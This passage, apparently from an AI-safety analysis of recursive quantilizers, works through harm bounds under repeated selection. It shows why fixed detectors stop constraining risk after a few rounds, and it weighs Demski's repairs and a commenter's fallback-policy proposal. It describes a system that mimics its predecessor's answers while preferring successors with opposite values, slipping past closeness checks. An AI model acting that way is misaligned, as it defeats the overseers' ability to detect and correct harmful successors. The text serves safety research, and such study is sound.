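However, d has to stay this high in every round. Like the judge in the previous section, a fixed detector will probably miss the same kind of harm every time, while selection can keep multiplying that harm by 1/q. At q = 0.1, the bound becomes uninformative in round seven instead of round six if a fixed detector misses 10% of the harm, and in round nine if it misses 0.1% (own arithmetic). A better detector therefore gives the developer a few more rounds but doesn't stop the bound from growing.

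To stop it, each new detector would have to catch 90% of the harm that all the previous ones missed, and quantilization doesn't provide such detectors.

False alarms are a smaller problem. If the detector wrongly discards 5% of all outputs in each round, the remaining ones become about 1.05 times as likely. Over ten rounds, this multiplies the bound by about 1.7 (own arithmetic).

### Demski's repairs

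In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suggested three changes to his recursive design. The main one was to limit the initial base to systems close to the current one. The quantilizer then only has to avoid the few bad modifications of a system that already works, rather than find a rare good system among many bad ones.

If this works, the risk adds up across stages instead of multiplying. Suppose at most one in a million neighbours of any sound system is catastrophic, and each system in a single line is selected from the neighbours of the previous one at q = 0.1. Each stage then adds a risk of at most one in 100,000, so 100 stages add at most one in 1,000 (own arithmetic). In the full design, every system has two parents, so the inherited risk could still double at each stage.

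The assumption has to hold for every system in the line, and Demski explained why that is hard. A system could give nearly all the same answers as the current one but prefer successors with the opposite values. It would count as a close neighbour, and its successor would cause the catastrophe. He suggested also comparing the answers of each system's successors, and then of their successors, but each extra comparison makes suitable neighbours harder to sample. Many small steps can also lead far from the original system, even if each system is safe relative to the one before it.

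His next suggestion was that each stage must improve on all the earlier ones, and that the process should stop when the next stage can't safely do so. Simple repetition has no such stopping point. But the requirement can force stronger selection. If the current system already scores higher than 99% of its neighbours, the quantilizer needs a q of 0.01 or less to guarantee an improvement, and the risk from that stage can be 100 times the risk under the base. A developer who refuses to go below q = 0.1 would then have to stop.

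Demski also considered requiring improvement in several respects at once, such as the quality of a system's answers and the safety of its reasoning. If four measures were independent and each had to be in the top half, only one neighbour in 16 would qualify, so the worst-case factor would be 16 instead of 2 (own arithmetic). The extra requirements help if harmful systems tend to fail at least one of them, but make the bound worse if harmful systems pass them all.

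His last suggestion was to require the chance of catastrophe to fall sharply at each stage, perhaps by half. If the first stage's risk is at most one in 100,000 and each later stage's risk is at most half the one before, the total never exceeds one in 50,000. This is the strongest of the three repairs because its bound would hold for any number of stages. At q = 0.1, halving the risk each time requires a detector that catches 95% of the remaining harm at every stage (own arithmetic).

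Someone has to verify that the risk falls. Testing soon becomes impractical, since each halving of the risk doubles the number of tests that must be passed without a failure. If the first check takes 3 million tests, the check after ten halvings takes about 3 billion. Demski proposed that earlier systems should estimate the risk of later ones, and warned that one bad estimate could itself become a catastrophe. If each estimate had a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad estimate over 100 stages would be about 10% (own arithmetic). The estimates would therefore have to become more reliable at least as quickly as the systems become safer, and Demski gave no argument that they would.

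A commenter on the post made a less ambitious proposal, in which the system would use its improved policy only in situations on an approved list and return to a safe baseline policy everywhere else. The list could grow over time. If the baseline is π0, the harm rate outside the list stays at π0's rate, and the bound loosens only for situations on the list. Suppose π0 does the harm once in a billion outputs in those situations. Three rounds at q = 0.1 then raise the rate there to at most one in a million (own arithmetic). The developer has to show that π0 is that safe in the listed situations and that the system can reliably tell when it has left them.
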